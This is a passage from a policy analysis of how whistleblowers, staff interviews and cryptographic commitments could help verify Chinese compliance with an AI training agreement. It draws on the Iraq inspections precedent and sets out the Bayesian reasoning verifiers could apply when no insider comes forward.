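**Interviews in China** need no exit approval, and an agreement could make them legal. The main danger is that the witness will say what the employer or the state wants. Baker and colleagues suggest asking about facts that should match the company's declarations. For example, an employee might read the declaration about their own project on a secure computer and enter whether it is accurate. A representative of each side would watch the employee but could not see the screen or keyboard, so the foreign side would learn no technical details from the declaration and the Chinese side would not see the employee's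 answer.

This arrangement would especially help the junior engineer, who may not know that the run is illegal but would notice if the declaration listed 2,000 chips and their own job had used 20,000.

If the company is breaking the agreement without the government's knowledge, an insider can also report it to Chinese officials, who may have good reason to stop it. Chinese law gives such reports some protection, and the insider does not have to deal with foreigners. Reporting to officials does not help if the government ordered the violation, which is the case a foreign verifier would worry about most.

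The third premise is therefore too strong as worded. An insider can contact verifiers remotely, but doing so is dangerous. An agreement could open a safer channel through interviews, but without one, an insider who speaks risks years in prison. In Beri and Baker's cases, organisations retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers, and fear of retaliation discouraged more than 40%. At least 87% of the whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons. But the sample contains only people who did report, and most of them could turn to American courts and newspapers.

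### What a long delay does to the evidence

The travel controls also reduce the value of testimony by delaying it. Suppose the undeclared run lasts from January to March 2027, and the employee leaves at the end of March with a two-year cooling-off period. If they wait until they can travel freely, they will reach a verifier in April 2029. By then the company will have finished the model, deployed it and probably replaced it.

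Whistleblowers in other fields have usually had more time. In Beri and Baker's sample, the wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of cases, and where its end date was known, it had typically lasted about three years. At least 67% of the whistleblowers first reported it within a year of discovering it, so many could still hope to stop it. If an insider discovered a three-month training run at its start and took a year to report it, the report would come nine months too late to stop it.

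The technical evidence may disappear quickly too. AI chips can run many kinds of computation, so inspecting one in 2029 would not show what it had computed in 2027. Baker and colleagues suggest that data stored for verification might be kept for only a few days if nobody finds a discrepancy, to protect users and companies from leaks. Harack and colleagues note that some of the data on how a model produces its answers is too large or too sensitive to keep after the model has run.

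Other evidence could still be useful after two years, including purchase contracts, construction records and the names of the people who approved a run. This evidence might show that China had cheated deliberately, which would matter to governments deciding whether to stay in the agreement. The former employee might also know that the same team was planning a second run.

An agreement could make late testimony easier to check by using **cryptographic commitments**, which Harack and colleagues discuss for other verification tasks. The company calculates a short string of characters from a file, such as a training log. It gives the string to the verifiers at the time of the run and keeps the file. The string alone reveals nothing useful about the file's contents. If the former employee says in 2029 that the log records 20,000 chips, the verifiers can ask for the log and repeat the calculation.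 If the result matches the original string, nobody has altered the file since 2027.

This works only for runs that the company has declared. It would reveal later changes to the company's records, but not a log that was false when submitted.

### What researchers expect from whistleblowers and interviews

Proposals for verifying AI agreements rely heavily on staff, partly because talking to people needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart rate both whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, three of which are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. The other three rely on technical devices that mostly still need research.

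There is more disagreement about whether such programmes would work against a determined government. Harack and colleagues describe an ambitious version in which the state being checked would designate a group of people certain to know the relevant facts. Each member would regularly travel to a secure, neutral building, where they could report a violation. Anyone who did could receive permanent sanctuary, with their family, in a country allied with neither side. Alternatively, many people could answer through a computer system over several days, and the verifier would see only the combined result.

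Harack and colleagues then describe three ways a government could defeat the scheme: hide the violation from everyone in the group, fill the group with loyal people, or privately threaten the members and their families. The verifier would find it very hard to prove that none of this had happened. They conclude that whistleblower systems can help in relatively open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not with militaries or secret government projects.

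As a partial answer, Baker and colleagues would require the state to send relevant employees on regular visits to an office that the verifiers secure, perhaps near the company. All visits would last the same length of time, so a long conversation would not give a whistleblower away. If the company left out important people or sent impostors, anyone in the group who knew could report it, so cheating would create more potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues call the programme's effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

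The disagreement is largely about how small a violation can be. A run that needs 200 researchers and a new data centre is hard to confine to trusted people, so Baker and colleagues' approach has a reasonable chance of working. A highly automated secret project with 20 vetted staff is much closer to what Harack and colleagues fear. The undeclared run in this example lies between the two, because the company is private and many people know something about the run, but the government already has ways to control the most important of them.

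Financial rewards are poorly suited to China. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If a Chinese engineer took money from a foreign body, prosecutors could more easily present the case as espionage, and the engineer could collect the reward safely only after leaving China for good. Protection probably matters more than money. Beri and Baker suggest that the United States offer foreign AI whistleblowers S visas, which are for informants. An S visa would help an engineer who had already left China, but it wouldn't help them get approval to leave.

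The proposals also differ on who should attend interviews. Article IX of the draft treaty has the United States and China interview researchers and lets a researcher's home state oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, an idea Scher repeats. A Chinese official could stop a foreign interviewer from asking for trade secrets or recruiting the researcher, but the researcher would then have to accuse China in front of that official. Scher and Thiergart instead want interviews held in neutral places with safety guarantees, which would be better for the witness but harder to negotiate.

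The draft treaty also puts auditors from both countries inside selected high-risk organisations. These auditors could learn a good deal from daily contact with staff, who would not need permission to travel to meet them. But unless the treaty provided otherwise, a private conversation with a foreign auditor could be as illegal as an email abroad.

### Private interviews in Iraq

The closest precedent for strong interview rights is *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441*, which the Council adopted on 8 November 2002 to test whether Iraq had given up its banned weapons. It gave inspectors from the UN commission UNMOVIC and the International Atomic Energy Agency private access to anyone they wished to interview. The inspectors could choose the place, inside or outside Iraq, and exclude Iraqi observers. They could also help interviewees and their families leave the country.

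On paper, this removed almost every obstacle that the four people face. The resolution also had more force behind it than an AI agreement is likely to have. According to the United Nations account of the meeting, the British representative told the Council that Iraq had to choose between complete disarmament and serious consequences. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002) records that Iraq accepted the resolution on 13 November and that inspectors were due to start work two weeks later.

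The interviews yielded little. At one point during the inspections, UNMOVIC had asked 13 Iraqis for private interviews and had held none, according to UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*. One man came to the hotel with an Iraqi official and insisted on a witness, and the next day another person refused to speak without one. A few private interviews took place later, but inspectors appear not to have used their power to take families abroad before the war ended the inspections in March 2003.

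The resolution bound the Iraqi government, but the interviewees declined to be interviewed in private. They may have acted on instructions. They may also have wanted a witness, because someone who talks to inspectors alone cannot prove afterwards that they revealed no secrets. A Chinese engineer would have the same reason to ask for a company lawyer in the room. The routine visits that Baker and colleagues describe might reduce this problem, since a private conversation looks less suspicious when all of the engineer's coworkers have one too.

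Iraq also gives a reason not to treat a refusal to talk alone as proof of guilt. American-led search teams found no stockpiles of the banned weapons after the invasion, so at least some of the people who refused may have had nothing to reveal.

### What verifiers can infer from silence

If no insider comes forward, verifiers should treat that as evidence that China is keeping the agreement only to the extent that an insider would be likely to report a violation.

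The following numbers are illustrative and leave out false reports. Suppose the verifiers initially think there is a 30% chance that China is violating the agreement. In 1,000 such situations, China would be violating it in 300 and complying in 700.

If insiders report half of all violations, 150 stay hidden. The verifiers then hear nothing in 850 cases, which are the 150 hidden violations and the 700 cases of compliance, so the chance of a violation given silence is 150 out of 850, or about 18%. If insiders report only one violation in twenty, 285 stay hidden, and the chance is 285 out of 985, or about 29%. The verifiers have then learned almost nothing from the silence, because the chance was 30% to begin with.

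| Share of violations that insiders report | Chance of a violation before silence | Chance of a violation after silence |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 30% | About 18% |
| One in twenty | 30% | About 29% |

If *p* is the starting chance of a violation and *r* is the chance that an insider would report one, the chance of a violation when no insider has reported one is *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

Small changes in individual courage or fear can make a large difference to *r*. Suppose 100 people know about a violation and decide independently whether to report it. If each has a 1 in 145 chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is about 1 in 2. If fear of prison lowers each person's chance to 1 in 2,000, the chance of at least one report falls to about 1 in 20. This calculation overstates how reassuring a large number of witnesses is, because their decisions would not really be independent.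 A single arrest or a warning to all staff could silence everyone at once.

If most potential informants could not safely speak for another two years, silence in the first month after a suspected run is weak evidence that no run took place. Verifiers would therefore have to estimate the chance of a report by a particular date, as well as the chance of ever receiving one.

A report of a violation is much stronger evidence than silence, but it isn't proof, because a dismissed employee or a rival company might invent one. A reward would add to the temptation. Baker and colleagues propose paying rewards only when the verifiers can independently confirm an allegation.

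### Treaty clauses and China's likely response

An agreement could make a report more likely, but it would have to address Chinese criminal law as well as the travel controls. Some of the clauses below are the researchers' proposals, and others follow from the Chinese rules.

| Clause | What it would change | China's likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Staff may lawfully answer verifiers' questions on agreed topics, and China changes its law accordingly | An answer within the agreed scope would no longer be an illegal supply of secrets or intelligence | It creates an exception to the state secrets system |
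| Verifiers choose whom to interview and speak to them without officials present | The company could not easily supply rehearsed witnesses | Staff might reveal unrelated secrets |
| Witnesses and close relatives may leave promptly | Exit approval, cooling-off periods and exit bans would not apply to them | Officials lose control over people they consider important |
| A third country offers asylum | Witnesses would not have to return and face prosecution | It could draw away leading researchers |
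| Companies keep training records and submit cryptographic commitments | Verifiers could check late testimony | It adds costs and a risk of leaks |
| China tells verifiers when it bars staff at declared AI companies from leaving, and why | An unexplained ban could justify an inspection | Foreigners would be reviewing security decisions |

The clause on lawful answers is the most important of these. Without it, an engineer who tells the truth in an official interview could face prosecution for saying more than the employer had authorised. A general promise not to punish whistleblowers would probably be too vague, because prosecutors could charge the engineer with supplying intelligence and say the case was unrelated to the interview.

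China would have serious reasons to refuse the clauses on leaving and asylum. Harack and colleagues warn that a whistleblower who defects to the verifying side could reveal every important secret they know, most of which would be unrelated to the agreement. The United States also competes with China for AI researchers, so Beijing would find it hard to distinguish an asylum programme from a recruitment one. Sanctuary in a neutral country would ease that concern, though a researcher who reached one could later move on to another country.

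Interviews inside China are easier to imagine. China belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit, although the inspected state's representatives may be present. The convention also allows inspections of any site at short notice with no right of refusal, but Scher notes that no member has ever used that power. China's membership therefore shows that it can agree to let foreign inspectors question its citizens under supervision, but not how it would react to an unannounced visit to a leading AI company.

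China also voted for Resolution 1441 while it held the Security Council's presidency, according to the Acronym Institute's *UNSC Resolution on Iraq* (2002). The vote is very weak evidence of what China would accept for itself, because the resolution imposed inspections on a weak state under threat of war, and China could veto any similar resolution against it.

Interviews could be more acceptable to China if they were reciprocal and narrow in scope. Reciprocity would give China the same access to staff at American companies, whose compliance it presumably wants to check. To limit the scope, Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree in advance on what staff may disclose and what verifiers may ask, and that staff may not hand over models, data or code. Chinese staff could then tell officials if a foreign interviewer exceeded those limits.

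The most realistic package would probably combine short, regular interviews inside China and the United States with commitments to the training records. All relevant staff would answer the same questions and have legal protection for their answers. This would give the junior engineer a fairly safe way to point out a false declaration. It would help the lead researcher less, because the authorities could watch and threaten them more closely, and it would do very little against a small secret project whose staff were never on any list given to the verifiers.

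If China were keeping the agreement, it would benefit from making reports easier. In the illustration above, if the chance of a report rose from one in twenty to one half, the other side's suspicion after hearing nothing would be 18% instead of 29%. A government that planned to cheat would want to make reports harder, so a refusal to allow any private interviews would be a reason for suspicion, but only a small one, because a complying government might also refuse in order to protect its secrets or keep its researchers.
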